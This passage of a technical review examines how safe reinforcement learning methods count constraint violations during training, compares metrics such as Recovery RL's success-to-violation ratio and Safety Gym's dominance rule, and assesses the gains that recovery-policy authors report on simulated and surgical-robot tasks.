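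*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) uses the same plot for SSkP, a method that learns short sequences of actions from recorded demonstrations and chooses those with a low predicted risk. At any point on the horizontal axis, the method with the higher curve had learned more after the same number of violations. A laboratory that can afford 50 repairs can compare the policies at 50 violations. The slope shows how much the agent improved per violation, so a flat stretch means it kept committing violations without improving.

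A plot of return against violations doesn't show how many training steps each method took. If one method reaches a return of 100 after 20 violations and 100,000 steps, and another reaches it after 20 violations and a million steps, their curves can be identical. Zhang and Guo's appendix shows the difference by plotting return and violations separately against steps.

The curves also have different lengths, because each one stops when the training steps run out. In all four of Zhang and Guo's tasks, the curve for a baseline called CPQ starts at a higher return than the other methods' curves and ends early at a very low one. Its short curve means few violations, but the agent never learned the task. An agent that never moves would appear as a single point on the vertical axis. If researchers average the curves over seeds, the right-hand end may include only the runs with the most violations,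 because the other runs' curves end sooner.

Zhang and Guo also propose a single number, the reward per time step divided by the number of violations:

$$\frac{\text{PtR}}{\#V}=\frac{1}{V}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{e=1}^{E}R_e$$

Here $R_e$ is the return of episode $e$, $E$ is the number of episodes, $T$ is the number of training steps and $V$ is the number of violations. On Zhang and Guo's Ant task, the method of Thomas and colleagues gets the best score, 28.68 against 23.54 for SSkP, evidently because its few violations made up for poor performance. Zhang and Guo say it failed to learn a good policy there. The score also depends on the units of the reward (SSkP gets 173.72 on one task and 0.72 on another), and it is undefined for a run without violations. If an agent earns reward and violates the constraint at steady rates, its score falls as training continues, because the reward per step stays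 the same while $V$ grows.

### Safety Gym's dominance rule

Ray and colleagues compare training runs with a rule. Every run that fails to satisfy the constraint ranks below every run that satisfies it. If two runs satisfy it and had equal numbers of training steps, run 1 dominates run 2 when

$$J_r(1)\ge J_r(2)\quad\text{and}\quad \rho_c(1)\le\rho_c(2)$$

and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. $J_r$ is the return and $\rho_c$ is the cost rate over the whole of training. The rule therefore takes account of the finished policy and of the harm done in producing it, without setting an exchange rate between return and cost. If Runs A and B from the previous section had equal returns, B would dominate, because its cost rate is slightly lower.

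Many pairs have no winner under this rule. Ray and colleagues compare algorithms by averaging the scores over groups of environments, again on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1. The table applies the rule to their two Lagrangian methods, which both came close enough to the budget to count as satisfying it.

| Environments | Return, PPO-Lagrangian | Return, TRPO-Lagrangian | Cost rate, PPO-Lagrangian | Cost rate, TRPO-Lagrangian | Which dominates? |
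|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.240 | 0.331 | 0.245 | 0.265 | neither |
| Recommended set of six | 0.380 | 0.565 | 0.323 | 0.322 | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Point robot | 0.348 | 0.565 | 0.278 | 0.274 | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Car robot | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.238 | 0.244 | neither |
| Doggo robot | 0.000 | 0.054 | 0.218 | 0.277 | neither |

On the set of six, TRPO-Lagrangian's return is about 50% higher, but it dominates only because its cost rate is also 0.001 lower. If its cost rate had been 0.002 higher, neither method would have dominated the other.

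The rule doesn't solve the problem of the passive agent either. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian has a return of zero but isn't dominated, because its cost rate is lower. An agent that never moves has a cost rate of zero, so only another agent with a cost rate of zero could dominate it.

CPO had a return of 0.784 over all 18 environments, more than twice that of either Lagrangian method, but ranks below both because it exceeded the budget by a wide margin. But a policy that exceeded the budget only slightly would also rank below a safe one with almost no return. Ray and colleagues relax this cutoff by accepting an average violation "within noise of zero", though they don't say how much noise to allow.

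### Recovery RL's ratio

Thananjeyan and colleagues combine the two sides into one number, which they calculate after every episode:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{S+1}{V+1}$$

The researchers combined task successes and violations in the ratio $(S+1)/(V+1)$, where $S$ is the number of episodes so far in which the agent completed the task and $V$ is the number that ended in a violation. Adding 1 to each count avoids division by zero. They tuned every method to maximise this ratio and used it for their main plots.

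They defend the ratio as a single measure of how efficiently each method trades task progress against safety. They leave return out of the main results because an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds or violates the constraint. Their supplement also plots successes and violations separately for every task, so readers can see which of them changed the ratio. The ratio is a fair summary, but its size is easy to misread.

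| Successes | Violations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 300 |
| 299 | 1 | 150 |
| 299 | 10 | 27.3 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 80 | 0.63 |

With 299 successes, the first violation cuts the ratio from 300 to 150, while the tenth cuts it from 30 to 27.3. A single collision can therefore make one method look twice as efficient as another. On a physical robot, the tenth collision may well do as much damage as the first.

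The ratio contains a hidden price for each violation. To make up for one more violation, an agent needs $x$ more successes, where

$$\frac{S+1+x}{V+2}=\frac{S+1}{V+1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=\frac{S+1}{V+1}$$

The number of additional successes needed to offset the next violation equals the current ratio. An agent with 299 successes and no violations needs 300 more successes to offset its first collision, while one with 299 successes and ten violations needs about 27 to offset its eleventh. A designer concerned with repair costs would probably penalize both collisions equally.

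Episodes that end in neither success nor violation don't count toward the ratio. An agent that stands still for 1,000 episodes scores 1, the same as an agent with 99 successes and 99 violations, and higher than one with 50 successes and 80 violations. This makes the ratio a poor guide early in training and on tasks where few methods succeed.

The ratio also tends to rise as the run continues after the agent has learned the task. Suppose an agent has 100 successes and 20 violations when it finishes learning, which gives a ratio of 4.8. It then succeeds in 95% of episodes and violates the constraint in 1%. After 1,000 more episodes the ratio is 33.9, and after another 1,000 it is 48.8, although the policy has not changed. The ratio will slowly approach 95, the success rate divided by the violation rate. If the violations stopped, it would grow without limit. Two ratios are therefore comparable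 only after the same number of episodes. Even then, if one method learns quickly with many violations and another learns slowly with few, a longer experiment could reverse their ranking.

Plots of the ratio have a sawtooth shape because the ratio climbs with each success and drops at each violation. When it is averaged over seeds, one run without violations can outweigh several others.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) proposes a different single number, the safe goal count, which is the number of training episodes in which the agent reached the goal without violating a constraint. A motionless agent scores 0, which is a clear improvement. The measure suits the paper's grid world, where an agent can pass through a forbidden cell and still reach the goal. It would not suit Recovery RL's tasks, where a violation ends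 the episode. Every successful episode there is already free of violations, so the safe goal count would equal the number of successes regardless of how many violations occurred in other episodes.

### Falls before success

For someone training a physical robot, the practical question is often how many accidents it will take to get a policy that works. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, measure this directly. Their method trains walking robots with a fixed recovery policy that takes over outside a safe region, and a violation is a fall that ends the episode. Falls-to-success is the number of training falls before the agent first reaches a reward threshold $z$ and holds it:

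$$F(z)=N(t_z)$$

$N$ is the cumulative count of falls, and $t_z$ is the first point at which a moving average of the reward reaches $z$ and stays there for a full window, about 5% of the run. On a plot of return against violations, this is where the curve crosses a horizontal line at $z$ and doesn't drop back below it during that window.

If runs did not have to keep meeting the threshold, standard PPO would count as successful in all ten runs instead of five on a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot. Daneshmand and colleagues keep this requirement because one noisy evaluation can push the average past the threshold.

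Daneshmand and colleagues treat runs that never reach the threshold as censored, a statistical term meaning that observation ended before the event happened. If a run had 40 falls and never succeeded, its falls-to-success is unknown but at least 40. If such runs were scored by their fall count, a policy that never succeeded and never fell would score 0 and look the safest. The researchers report how many runs succeeded, the average number of falls over those runs, and a lower bound for all runs together. Readers need the success count to interpret the average, because a method that succeeds in three runs out of ten may have succeeded only in the three easiest.

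The choice of threshold can change how the methods rank. On the HalfCheetah task, the researchers took their main threshold of 4,800 from a version of the environment in which episodes never end in a fall, and no method reached it on average. They set the thresholds for the other two tasks themselves. To show how the threshold affects the results, they report seven thresholds per task. At the lowest one for HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in all ten runs with about one fall, while SafeExplorer succeeded in nine with eight falls. At 2,850, the next threshold they discuss, and above, no method had both a higher success rate and fewer falls than SafeExplorer.

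Falls-to-success also leaves out every fall after the threshold. On the Ant task, SafeExplorer fell about 24 times before succeeding but averaged 866 falls over the whole run. The first figure is an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) and the second is an ordinary mean, but that can't account for most of the gap. The lower figure is the relevant one if training stops as soon as the robot works, and the higher one if training continues in the hope of a better policy. Daneshmand and colleagues also report total falls and final reward separately.

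### Return curves without the violating episodes

The return curves in the supplement to Recovery RL leave out episodes that violated the constraint. Thananjeyan and colleagues say this prevents a bias against algorithms that often violate it, and that the curves show the quality of the solutions found. The curves have gaps where a method had no safe episodes.

This creates a selection effect, because the curves average over different kinds of episode for different methods. Suppose a good run earns −10 from an easy starting position and −40 from a hard one. One method completes the task safely from both and averages −25. Another succeeds from the easy start but always crashes from the hard one. Its curve includes only the easy episodes and sits at −10, so the worse method looks better. The physical experiment had two starting positions, one harder than the other, and some of its curves represent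 only one of the three runs.

Including the violating episodes would not be a simple fix, because an early crash can cut short a run of negative rewards, as in the maze. In the Object Extraction task, a robot has to lift a block without toppling its neighbours and receives −1 per step. Toppling one after 5 steps gives a return of about −5, while lifting the right block after 25 steps gives about −25. Including the violating episodes here would make the careless method look better, which is the opposite of the bias the researchers mention. Leaving them out is defensible, but the plot then needs a second line showing the share of episodes it includes. The curves support the claim that Recovery RL's safe episodes tended to earn more, but they are weaker evidence for the broader claim that it learns more efficiently.

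### What a reader needs to recompute the measures

Three plots are enough to recompute all of these measures if they show each seed separately, use the same step axis, and have one unsmoothed point per episode:

1. the return of every episode, including those that ended in a violation
2. cumulative violations, or cumulative cost if episodes continue after an unsafe step
3. cumulative successes

The third plot is needed because readers generally can't tell from return whether the agent completed the task. The distance between neighbouring points gives the length of each episode.

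| Measure | How to get it from the three plots |
|---|---|
| Return against violations | pair the first two plots at each step |
| Dominance rule | average the return and cost of the last episodes, and divide total cost by total steps |
| Reward per step over violations | add up the returns, then divide by steps and by violations |
| Recovery RL's ratio | add 1 to successes and to violations, then divide |
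| Safe goal count | count the successful episodes in which cost stayed within the limit |
| Falls-to-success | smooth the return, find the first lasting crossing of the threshold, and read the violations there |
| Return of safe episodes | drop every episode in which the violation count rises |

Averaged curves would not be enough, because calculating falls-to-success requires the crossing point of each run, and the last row requires individual episodes. Plots of ten seeds and several methods would be crowded, so a data file with the same three columns would be more useful to readers. Recovery RL's supplement comes fairly close, with all three curves, but for the simulated tasks it averages them over ten runs, and it smooths the return over 100 episodes after removing episodes with violations.

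## What does Safety Gym measure, and does it suit recovery methods?

The choice of tasks affects a violation count as much as the choice of formula. Since 2019, many of the tasks in safe reinforcement learning have come from Safety Gym or from successors that copied its robots and cost signal. Recovery RL appeared in 2020 and used other tasks. It also defined an accident differently, which makes a recovery method's score on Safety Gym hard to interpret.

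### Robots, tasks and things to avoid

Ray and colleagues provide three simulated robots. Point moves on a flat surface, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so it must coordinate them even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and it must learn to walk before it can do anything else.

Safety Gym also has three tasks. The robot moves to a marked spot in Goal, presses the highlighted one of several buttons in Button, and pushes a box to a marked spot in Push. When it succeeds, a new target appears and the episode continues until the robot has taken 1,000 steps in total. The robot earns reward for progress towards the target as well as for reaching it.

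Five kinds of object can add cost:

- hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through but should stay out of
- vases, small blocks that it should not touch or move
- pillars, which are fixed obstacles
- gremlins, which move around and can run into it
- buttons other than the highlighted one

The cost for each step is at most 1, so touching a vase while inside a hazard adds no more cost than doing either alone. Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has nothing to avoid, so researchers can use it to check whether an algorithm can learn the task. Levels 1 and 2 make up the 18 constrained environments.

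| Task | What adds cost at level 1 | What adds cost at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | hazards | more hazards, and vases |
| Button | hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | more hazards and gremlins, wrong buttons |
| Push | hazards | more hazards, and pillars |

Safety Gym rearranges the objects at random at the start of each episode, so a robot that memorised one safe route would soon hit something. The robot has to rely on its sensors, mainly a simulated lidar that detects each kind of object separately.

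### The 2019 baselines

Safety Gym provides a cost signal, and users choose the budget. Ray and colleagues set a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode, which gives a target cost rate of 0.025 per step. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three seeds per environment. The scores below are averages over the 18 environments, again scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

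| Algorithm | Final return | Final violation | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The violation column includes only cost above the budget. Suppose PPO ends with a cost of 100 in some environment, 75 over the budget. A score of 0.026 then means an excess of about 2, while CPO's 0.593 means an excess of about 44. The last column includes all cost. If PPO's cost rate were 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's would be 0.0245, just inside the target, and CPO's would be 0.0646.

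The Lagrangian methods sacrificed much of their return for this safety, especially in the more crowded environments. TRPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.509 at level 1 and 0.153 at level 2. These results are now more a historical reference than a standard to beat. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warned that the scores may not show each algorithm's best performance.

### The reversal on CPO

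At each update, CPO estimates which small changes to the policy would satisfy the constraint and picks the one with the highest expected return. In the 2017 paper that introduced it, CPO enforced constraints better than Lagrangian methods did. Surprisingly, on Safety Gym, CPO exceeded the budget in nearly every environment, while the Lagrangian methods roughly kept to it. Joshua Achiam, the first author of the 2017 paper, also worked on Safety Gym, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the result.

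Ray and colleagues blame errors in CPO's estimates and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the 2017 version's learned predictor of failure, which helped to shape the cost, so they did not exactly repeat the earlier experiment.

Later results support part of the reversal. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared their own code for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian with OpenAI's original code and a third library. On all four navigation tasks in that comparison, CPO had a higher final cost than TRPO-Lagrangian in every library. But how far CPO exceeded the budget depended heavily on the code. On Point Goal at level 1, its cost was about twice the budget with OpenAI's code and 10% over it with the new code.

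On a wider set of tasks, the difference between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian mostly disappears. In the full results from Ji and colleagues, each finished over the budget on 12 of 20 navigation tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian did so on six. On six other tasks, where the constraint is a speed limit, CPO stayed within the budget on all six and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on two, once by only 1%.

How CPO compares with Lagrangian methods also depends on the cost budget. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) set the budget to zero on seven tasks. CPO had a lower cost than either Lagrangian method on all seven, but its return was negative on five. The 2019 table's result that Lagrangian methods beat CPO therefore applies only to navigation tasks with a budget of 25, and is partly specific to one implementation.

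### What the successors report

Safety Gym connects to its physics simulator through a software link that lost support after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt it as Safety-Gymnasium, which keeps the three robots and makes the camera images more realistic. The new version adds an ant and a racing car, speed-limit tasks, and tasks for several agents. It also adjusts the Point and Car robots to reduce shaking, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

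Their main tables give final return and final cost, but not the cost rate over training. A separate chart shows how often the cost during training was well above or below the limit. In that chart, PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung further in both directions than CPO's, a difference that does not appear in the final averages.

OmniSafe is a library of algorithms from an overlapping team. Its developers argue in their *Case Study* that violations during training matter, and they plot the distribution of return and cost over all training episodes, with five seeds. This covers more of training than a final score, but it doesn't show the order of events. They also remove points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which is an odd choice for a study of accidents because the worst episodes may be among them.

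*Benchmarks* from FSRL, another library, presents results as curves of reward and cost averaged over three seeds. The curves show the order of events but don't directly give the total cost.

| Suite or library | Main results | Recovery method among its algorithms? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (2019) | final return and cost, cost rate over training, learning curves | no |
| SafeRL-Kit (2022) | test return and cost rate, cost rate over training, learning curves | yes, Recovery RL |
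| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | final return and cost, with a chart of costs during training | no |
| OmniSafe (2023) | distributions of return and cost over training | no |
| CRAX (2026) | final return and cost, with violations during training in an appendix | no |

New methods often follow the same pattern. Wagner and colleagues, for example, average return and cost over the last 50 training episodes. They explicitly leave safe exploration out of scope because they assume training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. That is reasonable for their purpose, but such results give little information about how many accidents a method causes while learning.

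The lack of recovery methods in the standard libraries is a bigger obstacle. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 30 algorithms, including Lagrangian, model-based and offline ones, but none has a separate recovery policy. A researcher who takes baselines from these libraries will therefore compare a new method with many Lagrangian variants and no recovery method.

SafeRL-Kit is the exception. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) introduced the toolkit for autonomous driving, with Recovery RL among its first algorithms. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) then used it for six tasks, one of them from Safety Gym. All the algorithms share the same learning code, so differences in the results are more likely to come from the safety mechanisms. The evaluation also includes the cost rate over training, which the main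 Safety-Gymnasium tables omit.

### Episodes that continue

Safety Gym's most serious mismatch with recovery methods is that its episodes continue after a violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues designed Recovery RL for tasks in which a violation ends the episode. This difference affects both the algorithm and the violation count.

When the Point robot drives into a hazard, its cost $c_t$ becomes 1, and Recovery RL's Bellman equation sets the risk to 1 whatever the robot does next. A model-free recovery policy learns only to lower that estimate, so inside the hazard, training gives it no preference for moving out over moving further in. This didn't matter in the original maze, because a violation sent the robot back to the start.

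An obvious repair is to drop the factor that discards everything after the first violation:

$$Q_{\text{cost}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{cost}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

The critic now estimates a discounted count of unsafe steps, which is lower for actions that get the robot out sooner. But this count can be as high as $1/(1-\gamma_{\text{risk}})$, which is 2 with the maze's discount factor of 0.5 and 100 with a factor of 0.99, so the researcher has to tune the danger threshold again. A poor score could reflect the adaptation more than the original method.

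Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, met a similar mismatch. Their method has no recovery policy, but it too treats a violation as something that may end the run. In its calculations, each unsafe step lowers the agent's chance of "surviving", and reward counts only while the agent survives. If $G$ is the total cost up to a random stopping time, the survival probability is

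$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda G}\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets how severely each violation counts. A Safety Gym budget limits the average of $G$ instead. Take $\lambda=0.1$, and suppose nine runs in ten have no cost while the tenth has 100 unsafe steps. The survival probability is about 0.90 and the average cost is 10. If the tenth run has 1,000 unsafe steps instead, the survival probability is still about 0.90, but the average cost is 100.

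Milosevic and colleagues prove that the two quantities determine each other if the costs follow one particular exponential pattern, but not in general. On Safety-Gymnasium, the Ant and HalfCheetah tasks came closest to that pattern. Car Button clearly departed from it, and one version of their method either exceeded the cost limit or lost its return on that task, depending on the setting of $\lambda$. The result on Point Goal was less clear, as both versions were over the limit after one million steps, but one was within it after three million. A mismatch with the budget therefore hinders methods of this kind but does not always make them fail.

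A researcher could end each Safety Gym episode at the first unsafe step, and OmniSafe already has versions of PPO and TRPO for problems that end early. But the results would not be comparable with published scores from 1,000-step episodes.

Leaving the episodes unchanged and reporting a second number is easier. Wagner and colleagues report the share of episodes with no cost, and Recovery RL would count the remaining episodes as violations. On Car Push, the P3O algorithm incurred some cost in 24% of episodes and their own method in 29%, but P3O's average cost was 28, against 14 for their method. The difference in shares is small compared with the variation between seeds, but it shows how the two measures can favour different methods.

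### Hazards without consequences

Hazards in Safety Gym have no physical effect, and a robot that enters one can leave on the next step. It can drive straight through, incur a few units of cost and reach its goal sooner. Recovery RL is more useful when a mistake has lasting effects, as with the spilled milk.

Hazards are the only source of cost in six of the 18 constrained environments (Goal and Push at level 1, for each robot), and in four of the six environments that Ray and colleagues recommend to researchers with limited computing power. These environments test whether a robot can detect a forbidden area and steer around it in time, but they are a weak test of whether it can recover from a situation that is getting out of control.

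Button is a better choice because a gremlin can run into a robot that is standing still, so the recovery policy has to move the robot out of the way. Zhang and colleagues tested Recovery RL on a Goal task with the Point robot, one of the less demanding choices. Using the legged Doggo robot would not test whether a method prevents falls, because Safety Gym has no cost for falling. Ray and colleagues also designed Doggo to stay upright when its actions are random.

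### The budget and the missing data

A budget of 25 is a poor fit for a method meant to prevent accidents. Over 10 million training steps, a robot can have 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet the target cost rate. Ray and colleagues defend limits in general by arguing that a system usually becomes safe enough at some point, and that reducing cost further brings no useful gain. But they also chose the cost rate because it includes cost below the limit, which makes sense only if that cost still matters.

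Wagner and colleagues object that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and that a positive limit confuses the safety requirement with a setting of the algorithm. To test this, they raised the limit from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, the baselines became much less safe without a substantial increase in return. On the harder tasks, return rose modestly and safety clearly fell.

This is still the easiest mismatch to fix, because the budget is not built into Safety Gym. However, setting it to zero doesn't make zero cost achievable. Wagner and colleagues compared eleven methods on Point Goal at level 2, with zero cost as the aim. The highest share of cost-free episodes was 88%, and the method that reached it had a negative return.

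Safety Gym also doesn't include the offline data that Recovery RL needs, so each group would have to decide how much to collect and how varied it should be. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' Object Extraction task, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for good performance, and results were much worse with fewer. Two groups could therefore run the same algorithm on the same Safety Gym task and get different results because one had collected more useful examples of constraint violations.

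Pretraining also makes it unfair to compare Recovery RL with the 2019 baselines, which were trained from scratch. Thananjeyan and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by giving the same offline data to every method that used a safety critic.

### Reversibility

Ray and colleagues reject the idea that an agent is safe if it can undo everything it does. They accept reversibility as a rule of thumb for some robots but point out that requiring it would forbid good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a robot can't undo cooking an egg or posting a letter, but neither is an accident.

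This objection applies directly to *Leave no Trace*, in which the second policy must be able to return the agent to its starting state. It applies much less to Recovery RL, whose critic estimates the risk of events that the designer has marked as unacceptable. Cooking the egg would trigger the recovery policy only if it seemed likely to lead to one of those events. Ray and colleagues' position helps explain why Safety Gym doesn't measure whether a robot could have returned to safety. A step inside a hazard and a step touching a vase both incur a cost of 1, whether or not the robot could undo the result.

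### Where Safety Gym does fit

Safety Gym's cost signal suits Recovery RL well. Thananjeyan and colleagues limited their method to a cost of 0 or 1 because such a signal is easier to provide than a graded one. Safety Gym supplies this signal for every task, separately from the reward, so research groups don't each have to decide what counts as unsafe.

Safety Gym's random layouts make it a harder test than some of Recovery RL's original tasks. In the maze and two other navigation tasks, the robot observes only its own position, so a critic can learn that a certain spot is dangerous without learning to recognise a wall. In Safety Gym the same spot may be empty in one episode and inside a hazard in the next, so the critic has to connect danger with what the sensors detect. Doing well there would be better evidence that a recovery method could cope with a new room. But random layouts also add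 noise. Ji and colleagues found that performance fluctuated much more on the random navigation tasks than on the speed-limit tasks.

The recommended cost rate also covers all of training, so a recovery policy would lower it by preventing accidents.

### A benchmark for recovery methods

Thananjeyan and colleagues used six simulated tasks of their own and one on a physical robot, none of them from Safety Gym. They argue that ending the episode after a violation reflects real settings in which damage forces a robot to stop, and they leave less serious violations to future work. The tasks suit the method, but the method's designers also chose the test conditions.

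A fairer test would need situations in which danger develops over several steps and a good recovery policy can still escape. The benchmark's designers could check this with a hand-written recovery controller. The task is too hard to distinguish good recovery policies from bad ones if the controller almost never escapes, and a recovery policy is unnecessary if almost any action escapes. Pillars, gremlins and a cost for falling would be more useful than more hazards.

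The benchmark should also give every method that can use offline data the same fixed set, with a stated number of violations. The layouts in that data should differ from those in online training. Safety Gym's environment-builder already allows such a split, though Ray and colleagues didn't make one. They proposed a related experiment, in which an agent trains on one task and then moves to another with the same safety requirements. That experiment would directly test Thananjeyan and colleagues' claim that offline data can come from a different task in the same environment.

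Finally, each task should come in two versions, one that ends at the first violation and one that continues. Researchers could then report the number of violating episodes and unsafe steps alongside return. They could also test the finished agent with and without its recovery policy. SafeRL-Kit is the closest existing starting point because it includes Recovery RL, reports the cost rate over training and has tasks with physical collisions. But Zhang and colleagues designed their comparison to find a safe finished policy, and they say they did not aim to rule out violations during training.

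## What gains did the authors of recovery methods report?

The best-known results for recovery policies come from the researchers who proposed them. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with six other methods on six simulated tasks and a surgical robot. By their measure, it balanced successes against violations 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times better on the robot. Other groups have since reported up to 255 times fewer accidents during training, but these figures depend heavily on the baseline.

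### Recovery RL's tasks and baselines

A violation ends the episode in all seven tasks. The last column below gives the number of offline transitions for pretraining and, in brackets, how many of them contained a violation.

| Task | Goal | Violation | Offline data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 and 2 | steer a point past obstacles | touching an obstacle or the edge of the area | 8,000 each (455 and 778) |
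| Maze | cross from the left corridor to the right | touching a wall | 10,000 (1,163) |
| Image Maze | cross a shorter maze using only camera images | touching a wall | 20,000 (3,466) |
| Object Extraction | lift a red block out from among others | tilting any block by 15 degrees or more | 20,000 (363) |
| Object Extraction (Dynamic Obstacle) | the same, while another arm moves in and out | tilting a block or touching the other arm | 20,000 (896) |
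| Image Obstacle Avoidance (robot) | bring the instrument within 2 mm of a target | touching a 3D-printed obstacle | 6,000 (649) |

The robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot whose cable-driven arms are rather imprecise. Its policies received only images from an overhead camera. A neural network used the motor currents and joint positions to estimate whether the arm had hit something.

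The six baselines handle danger in different ways:

- Unconstrained ignores it.
- Reward Penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each violation.
- Lagrangian Relaxation applies the Lagrangian method to the safety critic's risk estimate.
- RSPO does the same with a penalty weight that shrinks steadily to zero.
- RCPO subtracts the weighted risk estimate from the reward.
- SQRL adds a filter for risky actions to Lagrangian Relaxation.

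All seven methods, including Recovery RL, learn the task with soft actor-critic (SAC). The last four baselines also use the same safety critic as Recovery RL, pretrained on the same data. This strengthens the comparison, because these methods start with the same information about danger and differ mainly in how they use it. Unconstrained and Reward Penalty get no offline data, which may explain some of their early violations. On the two extraction tasks, every method also gets 1,000 transitions from successful demonstrations to make exploration easier.

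The researchers ran each method with ten seeds in simulation and three on the robot.

### How large were the gains?

The headline figures compare values of the ratio $(S+1)/(V+1)$, where $S$ is the number of successes and $V$ the number of violations. If two methods succeed equally often, the successes cancel and the gain depends only on violations:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{V_{\text{baseline}}+1}{V_{\text{recovery}}+1}$$

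If both methods completed the task equally often and Recovery RL had 4 violations, for example, a gain of 2 would mean the baseline had 9 violations, and a gain of 20 would mean it had 99. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that the earlier methods often completed the task about as many times as Recovery RL but with many more violations, so most of the gain seems to come from safer training.

Recovery RL clearly beat every baseline on the four navigation and maze tasks, whether the recovery policy was a model-free network or a model-based planner. Thananjeyan and colleagues write on their project page that in the maze, the task policy at first kept heading straight for the goal and into the walls. The recovery policy kept pushing it back, so the agent bounced back and forth. Later the agent reached the goal with occasional help, and by the end of training it hardly needed the recovery policy.

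The results were weaker on the extraction tasks, where model-based recovery still clearly beat the baselines but model-free recovery did much less well. The researchers suggest that planning several steps ahead makes up for errors in the critic. This is plausible because the model-free policy learns only to pick the action with the lowest estimated risk, so a single bad estimate can mislead it. The researchers ran only the model-free version on the physical robot, so those results support a different version of Recovery RL than the simulated manipulation results do.

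With the moving arm, Recovery RL completed the task less often than the next best method. It was safer, so its ratio was still higher, but a user who mainly needed the block lifted might have preferred that method. In every simulated task except this one, Recovery RL's violation-free episodes reached high returns faster than those of the other methods.

Recovery RL did not always have the fewest violations. The Recovery RL paper describes the method as "among the safest" on every task and adds that it succeeded more often than any baseline that was safer. The ratio of successes to violations gives credit for those successes, but someone who cared only about avoiding violations would sometimes have chosen a different method.

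The robot experiment also had only two baselines, Unconstrained and Lagrangian Relaxation, so the threefold gain is over just one constrained method. Unconstrained never made progress from the harder of the two starting positions. In a second experiment, the robot had to reach a target without entering an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace, and Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations than both baselines. These results are encouraging for a physical system, but they don't show how Recovery RL would have compared with SQRL or a simple reward penalty on the robot. The reward penalty would have been worth including because the researchers noted that it worked surprisingly well in simulation.

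### Which parts of Recovery RL matter?

To find out which components produced the gains, Thananjeyan and colleagues removed them one at a time on Object Extraction.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No pretraining of the critic and recovery policy | much worse |
| No updates to either of them during online training | slightly worse |
| No relabelling of overridden actions | very few successes |
| 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000 | still good |
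| Fewer than 1,000 offline transitions | much worse |

The first two rows suggest that Recovery RL learns most of how to avoid danger before online training starts. Its low violation count therefore comes largely from the offline data. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after pretraining could simplify the theory with little loss in performance.

Little data was needed. Only 363 of the original 20,000 transitions contained a violation, so a set of 1,000 with the same mix would have contained about 18. That is a modest requirement if a supervisor can arrange those 18 topplings safely. But the researchers ran this test on only one task, always lifting a block from the same kind of arrangement, and a less predictable setting would probably need more data.

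Removing relabelling mainly cost Recovery RL its successes, so a plot of violations alone could have missed the problem.

### Why did violations still happen?

For each task, the researchers also calculated the share of violations that occurred while the recovery policy was in control. A high share means the critic flagged the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation, while a low share means the critic missed the danger.

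As in the earlier maze example, the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ and the danger threshold $\varepsilon$ limit how much warning the critic can give. A perfectly accurate critic would flag a certain violation $k$ steps away only if

$$k<\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln \gamma_{\text{risk}}}$$

The last two columns apply this formula to the published settings.

| Task | Recovery active, model-free | Recovery active, model-based | Steps of warning, model-free | Steps of warning, model-based |
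|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% | 2 | 2 |
| Image Maze | 72% | 58% | 5 | 5 |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% | 4 | 6 |
| Object Extraction (Dynamic Obstacle) | 55% | 27% | 6 | 8 |
| Image Obstacle Avoidance (robot) | 0% | not run | 5 | not run |

(The paper's table and its caption disagree about which of the two remaining tasks, Navigation 1 and 2, had any violations at all. Either way, there were very few.)

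On Object Extraction, the critic almost always detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to avoid the violation. Once a block has started to tip, the gripper may be unable to stop it, however good the recovery policy is. On the robot, the critic did not predict any of the violations, so the recovery policy never acted and a better one would not have helped.

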